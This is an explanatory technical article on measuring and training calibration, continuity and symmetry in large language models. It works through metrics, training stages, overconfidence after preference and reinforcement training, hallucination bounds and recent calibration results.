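# Can calibration, continuity and symmetry be trained into large language models without losing accuracy?

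## What do calibration, continuity and symmetry mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network that takes text as input and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To generate an answer, software repeatedly draws a token from those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers mostly compare models by accuracy, the share of questions a model answers correctly. But two models with the same accuracy can differ widely in how far a user can rely on any single answer. Calibration, continuity and symmetry are three of those differences.

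Calibration means that a model's confidence matches how often it is right. For example, about 70 per cent of the answers it gives with 70 per cent confidence should be correct. Continuity means that a small change in the input changes the output only a little. Two people who ask in slightly different words whether ibuprofen is safe with a cold should get the same advice. Symmetry means that certain changes to the input either leave the output the same or change it in a way known in advance. For example, a model asked to choose the capital of Australia from a list should pick Canberra whether it appears first or last.

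Calibration, continuity and symmetry are properties of a function. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) defines a language model as a function from a prompt to a probability distribution over strings of text. Different strings can express the same answer, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so the paper uses a second function to group strings by meaning and add up the probabilities within each group. Together, the two functions form an ordinary classifier, which assigns a probability to each possible answer. In the formulas below, f(x) is the list of possible answers and their probabilities when the question is x.

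### Measuring calibration

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being right. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three ways to measure it: multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the answer, sampling many answers and taking the share that agree, and having the model write out a number (verbalised confidence). These methods can give different results for the same model, so a calibration figure means little unless we know which method produced it. A model can also be calibrated about its next token without being calibrated about the meaning of a whole answer, and the meaning is what matters for open-ended questions.

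The commonest measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts N answers into bins B₁ to B_M by confidence, takes the gap between average accuracy and average confidence in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (|Bₘ| / N) · |acc(Bₘ) − conf(Bₘ)|

The Brier score needs no bins. With qᵢ for the confidence in answer i, and aᵢ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is the mean squared difference:

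Brier = (1/N) Σᵢ (qᵢ − aᵢ)²

Lower is better for both. A third metric, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting half. An AUROC of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

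Suppose a model answers ten questions, each with confidence 0.9, and gets seven right. All ten fall into one bin, so the ECE is |0.7 − 0.9| = 0.20. The Brier score is (7 × 0.01 + 3 × 0.81) / 10 = 0.25. If the model gave the same answers with confidence 0.7, the ECE would fall to 0 and the Brier score to (7 × 0.09 + 3 × 0.49) / 10 = 0.21.

| Confidence on all ten answers | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
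|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 70% | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 70% | 0 | 0.21 | 0.5 |

Calibration went from poor to perfect while accuracy stayed the same, because only the confidence attached to each answer changed. The last column shows that a perfect ECE can be of little use. A model that reports its average accuracy as its confidence in every answer has an ECE of zero, but it doesn't help the user tell the seven right answers from the three wrong ones. The Brier score depends on this separation as well as on calibration, so it would reach zero only if the model gave confidence 1 to the seven right answers and 0 to the three wrong ones.

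The Brier score is also a proper scoring rule, meaning that its expected value is lowest when the stated confidence equals the true probability. If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the expected score is p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q², which is minimized at q = p. Overstating or understating confidence raises the expected score, so the score can be used as a training target.

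### Measuring continuity

The mathematical yardstick for continuity is the Lipschitz constant, the largest ratio of change in output to change in input:

L = max over x ≠ x′ of d(f(x), f(x′)) / d(x, x′)

where d is a distance, of one kind for inputs and another for outputs. If L is 2 and two inputs lie 0.05 apart, their outputs can lie at most 0.1 apart. The difficulty is the input distance. Inside the network every token becomes a vector, and distances between vectors are easy to compute, but they do not track meaning reliably. "Take with food" and "do not take with food" share most of their words, and the right advice about them is opposite. Continuity in representation and continuity in meaning are therefore separate demands, and a model can meet the first and fail the second.

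For meaning, researchers reword questions and count how often the answer changes. With ŷ(x) for the model's final answer to x, and xᵢ′ for a rewording of question xᵢ, the flip rate is

flip rate = (1/N) Σᵢ 1[ŷ(xᵢ) ≠ ŷ(xᵢ′)]

where 1[…] is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This is a cruder instrument than L. A shift in probability from 0.51 to 0.49 can flip an answer, and a fall from 0.99 to 0.55 leaves it standing.

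*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng et al., 2026) uses several versions of the idea. The researchers had GPT-4.1-mini paraphrase questions from four factual and mathematical benchmarks, then discarded near-copies and paraphrases that failed two automatic checks of meaning. They ran 13 models on the rest with sampling switched off, so that random token choice could not explain a change between wordings. The mismatch rate is the share of questions on which the verdict for the original wording differs from the majority verdict across all wordings. The conditional flip rate is the share of questions answered correctly in the original wording for which the majority verdict is incorrect. The non-determinism rate, the strictest of the three, is the share of questions with at least two different verdicts across all wordings.

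Average accuracy typically moved by 0 to 5 per cent under rewording, while mismatch reached 23 per cent and non-determinism 47 per cent. On the factual benchmark SimpleQA, the majority-vote accuracy of GPT-3.5, now an old model, was 2.3 points below its accuracy on the original wording, yet the verdict changed on 21.8 per cent of the questions. Average accuracy can change so little because answers flip in both directions. If ten questions in a hundred turn from right to wrong and ten others from wrong to right, accuracy is unchanged even though a fifth of the answers have changed. A low flip rate proves little on its own, since a model that gives the same answer to every question never flips.

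### Measuring symmetry

A symmetry starts from an exact operation g on the input, such as swapping two options in a list. The model is invariant under g if

f(gx) = f(x)

and equivariant if the output changes in step, f(gx) = g′f(x), where g′ is the change that g ought to cause. Multiple-choice questions involve both. When Canberra moves from option A to option D, the chosen city should stay the same (invariance) and the chosen letter should move from A to D (equivariance). Negation calls for equivariance as well. A model that gives probability 0.8 to the claim that a bridge opened before 1900 should give 0.2 to the claim that it did not.

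The flip rate works here too, after undoing the operation on the output. Studies of position bias, the tendency to choose an option because of its position, often use a different measure. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer at position A for every question in a benchmark, then at B, C and D, and report the largest difference in accuracy between positions. When the models had to answer without worked examples or reasoning, that difference was 15.3 points for Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, and 3.6 points for GPT-5.2. This measure is convenient but is a weaker test than the equation above, because a model could get a different half of the questions right at each position and show no difference in accuracy, while being far from invariant.

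Rewording a question tests continuity in meaning, while exact operations such as reordering options, negating a statement or reversing a comparison test symmetry. The two are similar, and Faghih and colleagues speak of invariance under paraphrase, but a program can carry out the exact operations, and their correct effect on the answer follows by rule. Deciding whether two wordings mean the same thing takes judgement. Human annotators who checked about 1,250 of the paraphrase pairs accepted 92 to 98 per cent of them, depending on the dataset, so for some pairs a changed answer may not be an error by the model.

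### The stages of training

Training adjusts the network's weights to lower a loss, a number that measures how bad the output is. Current models go through several training stages with different losses. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents one such sequence in full, for a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. The network predicts each next token in ordinary text, and the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that followed. Olmo 3 trained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens in this way, then on another 100 billion tokens of selected material on mathematics, code and general knowledge. The result is a base model, which continues text and has little training in following instructions.

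Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) keeps the same loss but trains the model on prompts paired with good responses. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 used about 2.3 million of these pairs, many with long worked-out solutions that stronger models had written.

Preference training uses comparisons between responses instead of a single good response. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns to predict which responses people prefer, and the language model is then trained to produce responses that the reward model scores highly. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. For Olmo 3, a model with 32 billion parameters generated the chosen responses and a model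 with 0.6 billion generated the rejected ones, over 200,000 prompts.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) needs no model response to imitate. The model produces its own attempt, a program checks it against a known answer or a set of tests, and the reward is typically 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The usual algorithm is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. It samples a group of answers to the same question and scores each against the rest:

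advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

If two of eight answers are right, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each right answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training then makes the right answers more probable and the wrong ones less probable. When all eight answers are right, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) attributes this weakness to the lack of a separate model for estimating values. The 0-or-1 reward also doesn't depend on confidence, so a lucky guess gets the same reward as a sound derivation.

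### Four ways to impose a property

A developer who wants one of the three properties can add a penalty to the loss, making the total task loss + λ × penalty. The penalty might measure how much the model's output distributions differ between a question and its paraphrase, and λ sets the penalty's weight relative to the task loss. If λ is too large, the model may minimize the total loss by giving the same output for every input.

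During reinforcement learning, the natural way to train calibration is through the reward. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2025) has the model state a confidence q, then gives a reward of 1 − (q − 1)² for a right answer and −q² for a wrong one. At confidence 0.9, a right answer gets 0.99 and a wrong one gets −0.81; at confidence 0.1, a wrong answer gets only −0.01. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) rewards a pattern across sampled answers instead of using a stated confidence, so that agreement among the answers becomes a sign of correctness.

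Data augmentation changes neither the loss nor the reward. The developer shows the model the same question in several orders or wordings, always with the matching right answer, and relies on the model to generalise. Changing the architecture is the most demanding approach, but it gives an exact guarantee. A network that scores each option separately, with no information about its place in the list, cannot depend on the order, whatever its weights. Penalties, rewards and augmented data only encourage a property on inputs similar to those in training, but they can be used with almost any existing model, which probably explains much of their popularity.

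Post-hoc calibration differs from all four because it adjusts confidence after training and leaves the answers unchanged. Its best-known form, temperature scaling, rescales the model's probabilities with a single number.

### What counts as no loss of accuracy

A claim that a training objective does not reduce accuracy should be tested against a model trained without that objective, rather than against the base model. In one experiment by Damani and colleagues, a 7-billion-parameter model scored 56.1 per cent on mathematics before reinforcement learning and 72.2 per cent after a short SFT warm-up and training with the confidence reward, a gain of 16 points. Ordinary RLVR, which has no reward for calibration, reached 72.9 per cent, so the fairer comparison shows a small loss.

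The baseline should also be trained for as long as the model it is compared with. Ettinger and colleagues first released their 32-billion-parameter reasoning model after 750 steps of reinforcement learning, then continued the same run to 2,300 steps. Accuracy on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, rose from 72.5 to 78.1 per cent with no new objective. A similar gain from longer training could hide a five-point loss of accuracy caused by a calibration method.

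Prompt format can matter almost as much. Ma and colleagues tested a model trained with plain GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. It averaged 60.4 per cent with the usual prompt and 57.4 when the prompt also asked for its confidence. The untrained model dropped by a similar amount, from 49.0 to 46.4. Three points are larger than many of the effects in dispute, so models being compared need the same prompt. Damani and colleagues made such a comparison on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from more than one paragraph. Given the same instructions to analyse uncertainty, the RLVR model scored 62.3 per cent and the model trained with the confidence reward scored 62.1.

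Training can also reduce accuracy outside the training domain. The model with the SFT warm-up scored only 0.7 points below RLVR on mathematics, but on other kinds of questions it scored 43.8 per cent against RLVR's 52.5. The model trained on HotpotQA with the confidence reward was 0.9 points behind ordinary RLVR in its own domain (62.1 against 63.0, each with its own prompt) but 2.3 points ahead elsewhere. A fair comparison therefore uses the same starting model, trained for equally long without the extra objective and prompted in the same format, and tests both models on tasks inside and outside the training domain.

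ECE can fall merely because accuracy rises. If the model in the ten-answer example learned to get nine questions right and kept stating 0.9, its ECE would drop from 0.20 to zero. When Ma and colleagues trained a model with plain GRPO, ECE from token probabilities fell from 0.311 to 0.248 as accuracy rose by 11 points. But positive calibration error, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362. (By their printed formula it could never exceed ECE, so the reported values presumably use another weighting, and the direction of the change is more reliable than its size.) On the 2024 AIME problems, average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 during the same kind of training. ECE is therefore hard to interpret unless accuracy and average confidence are reported with it.

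## Is a model that predicts text well already calibrated, and what spoils it?

The pretraining loss, like the Brier score, is a proper scoring rule, so there is some reason to expect calibration from pretraining alone. Base models are in fact well calibrated on many kinds of question. Later training stages, which use other objectives, often make them overconfident.

### Calibration and refinement

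The Brier score splits into two parts, only one of which concerns calibration. Take all the answers that a model gives with confidence qₖ. Suppose there are nₖ of them and a share rₖ is right. Each right answer costs (1 − qₖ)² and each wrong one qₖ², so the average cost in the group is

rₖ(1 − qₖ)² + (1 − rₖ)qₖ² = (qₖ − rₖ)² + rₖ(1 − rₖ)

Averaging over the groups, weighted by size, gives

Brier = Σₖ (nₖ/N)(qₖ − rₖ)² + Σₖ (nₖ/N) rₖ(1 − rₖ)

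The first sum is the calibration part, which is zero when confidence matches the share of right answers in every group. The second is the refinement part, which is small when the answers in each group are almost all right or almost all wrong.

For the model that gave ten answers at confidence 0.9 and got seven right, the Brier score splits into (0.9 − 0.7)² + 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25. Stating 0.7 instead removes the 0.04 but leaves the refinement part at 0.21. To lower that part, the model has to separate the answers that are more likely to be right from those that are less likely. If it stated 1.0 for five answers that were all right and 0.4 for five of which two were right, it would still be perfectly calibrated, and its Brier score would be 0.12.

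Kalai and Vempala (2023) point out in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that a forecaster who gives the average annual chance of rain every morning is calibrated. That forecast is useless for deciding whether to take an umbrella, so calibration alone does not bring accuracy. But calibration need not reduce accuracy either. Błasiok, Gopalan and colleagues (2023) observe in *When Does Optimizing a Proper Loss Yield Calibration?* that a predictor that always gave the true probability would be both calibrated and as accurate as possible.

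### Why a low loss can bring calibration

The ten-answer model could have lowered its loss simply by replacing 0.9 with 0.7 wherever it occurred. Błasiok and colleagues make this an exact criterion. For any strictly proper loss (one that only the true probability minimizes), a predictor is perfectly calibrated if and only if no function κ, applied to its stated probabilities, lowers its expected loss.

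If the predictor is calibrated, the event happens with frequency v among the cases where it predicts v. A proper loss on those cases is lowest at v, so changing the prediction to another value can't lower the loss. If the predictor is not calibrated, replacing each v with the observed frequency lowers the loss.

A predictor with a high loss can still meet the criterion, as long as no easy improvement remains. The forecaster who gives the same number every day meets it, because changing that number would not lower the loss.

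A neural network can't carry out every conceivable κ, so the quantitative version of the result allows only gentle revisions, in which the change κ(v) − v has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1. The post-processing gap is the largest fall in expected squared loss that such a revision can achieve. Błasiok and colleagues compare it with the smooth calibration error (smCE), a relative of ECE that does not jump when a prediction crosses the edge of a bin, and prove that

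smCE² ≤ post-processing gap ≤ 2 · smCE

In the ten-answer example smCE is 0.2 and the gap is 0.04, so the left-hand inequality holds with equality.

A deep network can implement a gentle revision with a few extra layers, so a large network trained until no easy gain is left should be close to calibrated. Błasiok and colleagues acknowledge that this inference is a heuristic, and it fails for some kinds of model. Their counterexample is logistic regression, which fits a single S-shaped curve to the data. Half the cases belong to class 0, spread evenly between −3 and 1, and half to class 1, spread evenly between −1 and 3. The true probability of class 1 therefore rises in two steps, from 0 to 0.5 and then to 1. An S-shaped curve can't match these steps, so the best-fitting one is badly miscalibrated even though it minimizes a proper loss among such curves.

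The loss also has to be low on new data. Older image classifiers fitted small training sets almost perfectly, so their training loss was a poor guide to their loss on new images, and they were overconfident. Many language models go through their pretraining text only once, so their training loss is nearly the same as their loss on new text.

### From tokens to meanings

Next-token calibration is enough for a multiple-choice question, where the next token is the letter of the answer. For each open question, Nakkiran and colleagues sample 50 responses, group them by meaning, and take the largest group's share as the model's confidence. They then check whether that group's answer is right.

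Suppose that on some set of questions the largest group holds 70 per cent of the probability but is right only 60 per cent of the time. The model could lower its loss by multiplying the probability of every string in that group by about 0.64 and rescaling so that the total is 1 again, which brings the group down to 60 per cent. In general, with c for the share of the largest group and τ for any function with values between −1 and 1, the revised model is

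p′(z | x) ∝ p(z | x) · exp(τ(c)) if string z is in the largest group, and ∝ p(z | x) otherwise

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is perfectly calibrated about meanings if and only if no choice of τ lowers its expected loss. This is Błasiok's criterion applied to groups of strings instead of single predictions.

But a language model writes one token at a time, so it would have to start making the adjustment at the first token. To do that, the network must already contain information about how probable each final answer is. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore predict that a base model will be calibrated on questions where it can predict the distribution of its own answers from the question alone, even if it can't predict the right answer. They fully prove only the equivalence. For the rest of the argument, they prove weaker versions of the steps and rely on experiments.

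They ran more than 650 evaluations on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, from the Qwen, Mistral and Llama families among others. Two of the four datasets contained mathematics problems (GSM8K and OpenMathInstruct-2) and two contained factual questions (TriviaQA and SimpleQA). The models answered in a word or phrase, in a full sentence, or after a chain of thought, which is reasoning written out step by step. Base models that answered without a chain of thought were nearly all well calibrated, including those with a billion parameters or fewer, and their calibration error did not correlate with their accuracy. So better text prediction made these models more accurate, but the small models' confidence already matched their lower accuracy.

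Base models became miscalibrated on mathematics when they used a chain of thought. The theory had predicted this, because a model usually can't determine its final answer until it has done the working. The models were underconfident, which was less expected. On GSM8K the most common answer was almost always right, but it often made up only a weak plurality of the 50 samples.

The researchers also tested the mechanism more directly by training a small add-on for each of five Qwen2.5 base models to predict the distribution of the model's own answers from the question alone. The model was better calibrated when the add-on's prediction was closer to the true distribution. This supports the theory, though the test used one model family and one dataset.

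### Why later training causes overconfidence

The same paper's clearest comparison of training stages uses three versions of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model. The base model and the supervised fine-tuned version were fairly well calibrated, but the version that was then trained with DPO was significantly miscalibrated. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same proper loss as pretraining, whereas DPO uses a loss based on comparisons between two responses. If one response always wins, the DPO loss keeps falling as the model raises that response's probability relative to the other's, even when the probability no longer matches how often the response is correct.

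Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness has a similar effect, which a small calculation makes visible. Suppose a model can't tell which of two answers is right on a certain type of question, and answer A is right 60 per cent of the time. Under the pretraining loss, the best policy is to give A a probability of 0.6. Under a 0-or-1 reward, a model that gives A with probability π earns on average

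0.6π + 0.4(1 − π) = 0.4 + 0.2π

which is highest at π = 1. Moving from π = 0.6 to π = 1 raises the expected reward from 0.52 to 0.60. The model now gives answer A in every sample, so its confidence, read from repeated samples, is 100 per cent while its accuracy is 60. The gain in accuracy is real, and the same change that produced it destroyed the calibration.

In Ma and colleagues' formal argument, the expected reward on a single question equals the total probability of all correct trajectories (complete responses, including the reasoning). The reward is therefore highest whenever all the probability is on correct trajectories, however it is divided among them. Their claim that every optimum puts all the probability on one correct trajectory is too strong. The model can collapse onto one trajectory, but whether it does depends on the algorithm and the data.

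When Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO, its confidence on the 2024 AIME problems rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. The starting confidence was already far too high for problems this hard, so reinforcement learning amplified an existing overconfidence. The variance of the model's confidence also fell, from 0.006 to about 0.001, which is bad for users because near-identical confidences make it hard to tell good answers from bad ones. Ma and colleagues add that a network's outputs vary continuously with its input, while the right answer can change abruptly. Near-certainty learned on one question can therefore carry over to a similar question with a different answer.

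Distillation, in which a model learns to imitate a teacher, can also cause overconfidence. In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) studied a variant in which the teacher is a copy of the student that is also given a worked solution or feedback. This extra information justifies the teacher's near-certainty, but the student learns to express the same certainty from the question alone. When they trained Qwen3-8B on science questions with one such method, its mean stated confidence rose from 0.897 to 0.972.

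However, the same training raised accuracy from 31.0 to 49.1 per cent, so the gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 58.7 to 48.1 points. The model ended up almost certain of its answers but wrong about half the time. In this experiment, then, distillation left most of the overconfidence in place, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as making overconfidence worse.

### Must a calibrated model state falsehoods?

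The results so far give no reason to think that calibration and truth conflict. Kalai and Vempala prove a theorem that seems to show that they do. It concerns arbitrary facts, such as what a particular person had for lunch last Tuesday, which a model could not work out from any general rule. The theorem assumes that the training data contain no false statements and at most one such fact per document, and that the model generates text without a prompt. It also assumes that false statements of this kind greatly outnumber true ones, and that all the statements missing from the training data are equally likely to be true.

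Let MF be the number of facts that appear exactly once in the training data, divided by the number n of documents. Then, with probability at least 99 per cent over training sets,

rate of false statements ≥ MF − miscalibration − 300 · (true statements / false statements) − 7/√n

The last two terms are tiny in realistic cases. With a million false statements for every true one and a billion documents, they add up to about 0.0005. So if a fifth of the facts in the data appear only once, almost a fifth of a calibrated model's outputs of this kind must be false.

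The argument starts from the Good–Turing estimate, an old result in statistics, by which the share of observations seen exactly once approximates the chance that the next observation will be new. If MF is 0.2, about a fifth of the true statements in future text will be new to the model. A calibrated model must assign about that much probability to unseen statements. It cannot distinguish the true ones from the false, and far more of them are false, so nearly all of this probability goes to falsehoods.

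A model could avoid every falsehood by only repeating statements from its training data, but it would then be miscalibrated by at least about 0.2. Predicting what people will write therefore conflicts with asserting only what is true. This doesn't put calibration in conflict with accuracy in answering questions, because calibration here means generating statements about as often as they occur in text, whereas in question answering it means that confidence in an answer matches the chance of being right. A model that gives its best guess about the lunch with 1 per cent confidence, or says that it doesn't know, can be perfectly calibrated in the second sense without misleading anyone. Base models seldom do this, partly because people rarely write a sentence and then admit that they have no idea.

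Kalai and Vempala warn against reading the theorem as proof that false statements are inevitable. The theorem gives no statistical reason for errors in arithmetic, or for made-up references to articles mentioned many times in the training data. As remedies, they suggest further training after pretraining and looking facts up in a database.

Later papers refine the result. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that some false statements must occur from the claim about how often they occur, and notes that under weaker assumptions the bound becomes vacuous once the training set is large enough. In the experiments in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), the link between one-off facts, miscalibration and falsehoods was much stronger for some types of model and data than for others, so the inequality is more useful as a qualitative guide than as a formula for predicting error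 rates. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) extends the analysis to models that respond to prompts, and again finds that training objectives lead to errors even when the data contain none.

### Calibration errors of current models

The best-known early evidence that post-training harms calibration is a pair of plots that OpenAI published for GPT-4 in 2023, which Kalai and Vempala reprint. The plots show that calibration error on a multiple-choice exam was larger after reinforcement learning than before. *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023) reports that GPT-4 was better calibrated than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, on medical licensing questions. Answers to which GPT-4 gave an average probability of 0.96 were right 93 per cent of the time, compared with 55 per cent for GPT-3.5 at a similar probability.

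Recent measurements of commercial models mostly use verbalised confidence, because developers often don't give access to token probabilities. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 private four-choice questions, asking each question three times. A quarter of the questions were deliberately unknowable, such as one about the past colour of a particular kiosk in Madrid. One human volunteer answered the same questions with internet access and a minute for each.

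| Respondent | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.053 | 0.105 |
| GPT-5 (standard reasoning effort) | 76.6% | 0.067 | 0.117 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.069 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.086 | 0.103 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.344 | 0.367 |

Guessing at random and always stating 25 per cent would give a Brier score of 0.1875, all of it refinement, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite would have improved its score from 0.367 to about 0.25 by stating its own average accuracy every time. But Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly underconfident in all four categories of question. So post-training doesn't always lead to overconfidence, though the developers haven't published enough about their methods to show what made the difference.

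Calibration depends at least as much on the task as on the model. On a benchmark of mathematical proofs, *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports average calibration errors of 0.12 for GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 and 0.13 for Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2's error was 0.008 at its highest confidence level but 0.5 at the level where it was worst calibrated. Sánchez (2026), in *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong*, tested newer models on reading charts. GPT-5.6 Sol stated an average confidence of 97.9 per cent and was right 97.1 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was equally accurate but stated 89.3 per cent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro stated 97.8 per cent and was right only 84.3 per cent of the time. On a harder test, which required linking facts across financial documents, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy was 82.9 per cent even when it was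 given only the relevant files. Sánchez reports that models in this test stated the same confidence whether they were right or wrong. The test had only 41 questions, and an audit found that several of its conclusions depended on the automatic grader.

The largest calibration error comes from the hardest task. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?*, Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026) had ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra list open conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50 per cent chance of resolving, then attempt them. Its mean forecast on the 87 valid problems was 61.7 per cent, but it solved nine, or 10.3 per cent. The ECE was 0.513 and the Brier score 0.351.

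Based on the published results for each band of confidence, about 0.27 of that Brier score is calibration error and about 0.08 is refinement, the error that would remain if the forecasts were corrected after the fact. Correcting them would therefore remove most of the error, but the result would be only slightly better than always forecasting the base rate of 10.3 per cent, which would have scored 0.093. The forecasts did contain some information, with an AUROC of 0.714, and the 17 problems with forecasts of 75 per cent or more included four of the nine successes.

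Two features of the design probably make the model look worse than it would on an ordinary set of questions. The model chose the problems itself and kept only those it forecast a high chance of solving, which favours problems whose difficulty it had underestimated. It also had to predict whether it would succeed before doing the work, which is harder than judging a finished answer.

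## Can calibration be added to supervised fine-tuning and preference training?

A developer can correct much of a model's overconfidence after training without changing its answers. Calibrating during training takes more computation and risks lowering accuracy, so it is worth doing only if it works better than correcting the model afterward.

### Temperature scaling

Before a network outputs probabilities, it computes a score, called a logit, for every possible next token. Temperature scaling divides all the logits by one positive number T:

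pⱼ = exp(zⱼ / T) / Σₖ exp(zₖ / T)

Suppose the logits for four answer options are 4, 2, 1 and 0. With T = 1 the top option gets a probability of 0.83, and with T = 2 it gets 0.58. Dividing all the logits by the same positive number can't change which is largest, so a model that always gives its most probable option has the same accuracy at every T. Developers pick the T that gives the best probabilities on held-out questions.

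In *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025) substantially reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) of four open models that were overconfident after preference training. On multiple-choice questions, ECE fell from 0.14–0.20 to 0.06–0.11.

The guarantee about accuracy weakens when the model samples its answers. In the example above, sampling returns the top option 83 per cent of the time at T = 1 but only 58 per cent at T = 2, so if that option is right, accuracy on the question drops by 25 points. In a long response, a higher temperature also makes every step of the reasoning more random. *CATTO* (Parikh, Sai and colleagues, 2026) applied temperature scaling to a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B and sampled its answers. Across five datasets, accuracy changed by between −2.8 and +2.0 points compared with greedy decoding, which always takes the most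 probable token. A developer can avoid this change in accuracy by generating the answer at the usual temperature and using the fitted T only to calculate the confidence.

With verbalised confidence, the number is part of the generated text. If "90" is the model's most probable output, greedy decoding produces "90" at every temperature T, so changing T affects neither the answers nor the stated confidence. Under sampling, a higher T makes other numbers more frequent, but there is no reason to expect them to be more accurate. It works better to use a lookup table that replaces each stated number with the share of held-out questions the model answered correctly when it gave that number. The model needs training to write better numbers itself, usually with a reward for honest confidence.

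A temperature fitted on one kind of question may also be wrong for another. When Parikh and colleagues trained on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and tested on five other datasets, temperature scaling raised ECE on four of them.

### Soft calibration losses for image classifiers

The obvious training method is to add ECE to the loss, but ECE depends on which bin each answer falls into. Bin membership doesn't respond to a small change in confidence until the confidence crosses an edge, and then it jumps, so it gives gradient descent nothing to follow. In 2021, Karandikar, Cain and colleagues, in *Soft Calibration Objectives for Neural Networks*, replaced the bins with overlapping ones. An answer with confidence c belongs to bin j to the degree

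uⱼ(c) = exp(−(c − ξⱼ)² / τ) / Σₖ exp(−(c − ξₖ)² / τ)

where ξⱼ is the centre of the bin and τ controls the overlap. As τ shrinks, the soft bins turn into ordinary ones. Accuracy and average confidence per bin now vary smoothly with c, so the resulting error can serve as a penalty next to the usual classification loss.

On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, this kind of penalty cut ECE by 82 per cent compared with ordinary training, and by 70 per cent compared with an ordinary network rescaled after training (temperature scaling). Accuracy fell by 0.7 per cent in relative terms, and the drop was also below 1 per cent on the two other image datasets. Training could therefore calibrate image classifiers better than temperature scaling, with little loss of accuracy. But those networks were trained from scratch, whereas a language model has already learned many of the answers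 before fine-tuning.

### Fine-tuning after preference training

Xiao and colleagues developed calibration-aware fine-tuning (CFT), which starts from a preference-trained model. They trained on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU and two other benchmarks, with the loss −log π(y | x), where y is the letter of the right option. They also designed a penalty for calibration error, but CFT gave similar results with and without it, so they reported the version without. That version is supervised fine-tuning on multiple-choice answers. It probably works because this loss, unlike the preference loss, is a proper scoring rule.

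| Model | ECE before | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, CFT | Accuracy before | Accuracy, CFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-Tulu-8B | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3% | 64.1% |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4% | 44.8% |
| Olmo 2-7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1% | 66.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3% | 65.1% |

CFT beats temperature scaling on all four models here, but clearly on only one. Temperature scaling is better on all four for classwise ECE, which is computed from the probability of every option instead of only the top one. Xiao and colleagues chose these models because they were poorly calibrated, and left out the official Llama-3.1-8B because it was already decently calibrated.

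The accuracy gains need the same caution, because they are measured against the model before fine-tuning, which had not seen the 3,000 questions. A fairer comparison is with label smoothing, which fine-tunes the model on slightly softened targets (for example, 0.9 for the right option, with the rest spread over the others). CFT's accuracy ranged from 2.0 points below that of label smoothing to 0.4 points above it. CFT does not seem to have harmed general answer quality. When GPT-4 compared each CFT model's responses with those of the original model, it chose the CFT response in 46 to 62 per cent of cases.

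Xiao and colleagues also offer a theory of when calibration must cost accuracy. Let a* be the highest accuracy that a perfectly calibrated model can reach. A model with accuracy a no higher than a* is in the calibratable regime, where it can become perfectly calibrated without losing accuracy. Above a* lies the non-calibratable regime, where some calibration error must remain. For a well-trained model in either regime,

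ECE ≤ 2 · |a* − a|

If a* is 60 per cent, a well-trained model with 55 per cent accuracy has an ECE of at most 0.10, which could be reduced to zero. At 70 per cent accuracy, the ECE is at most 0.20 but cannot reach zero.

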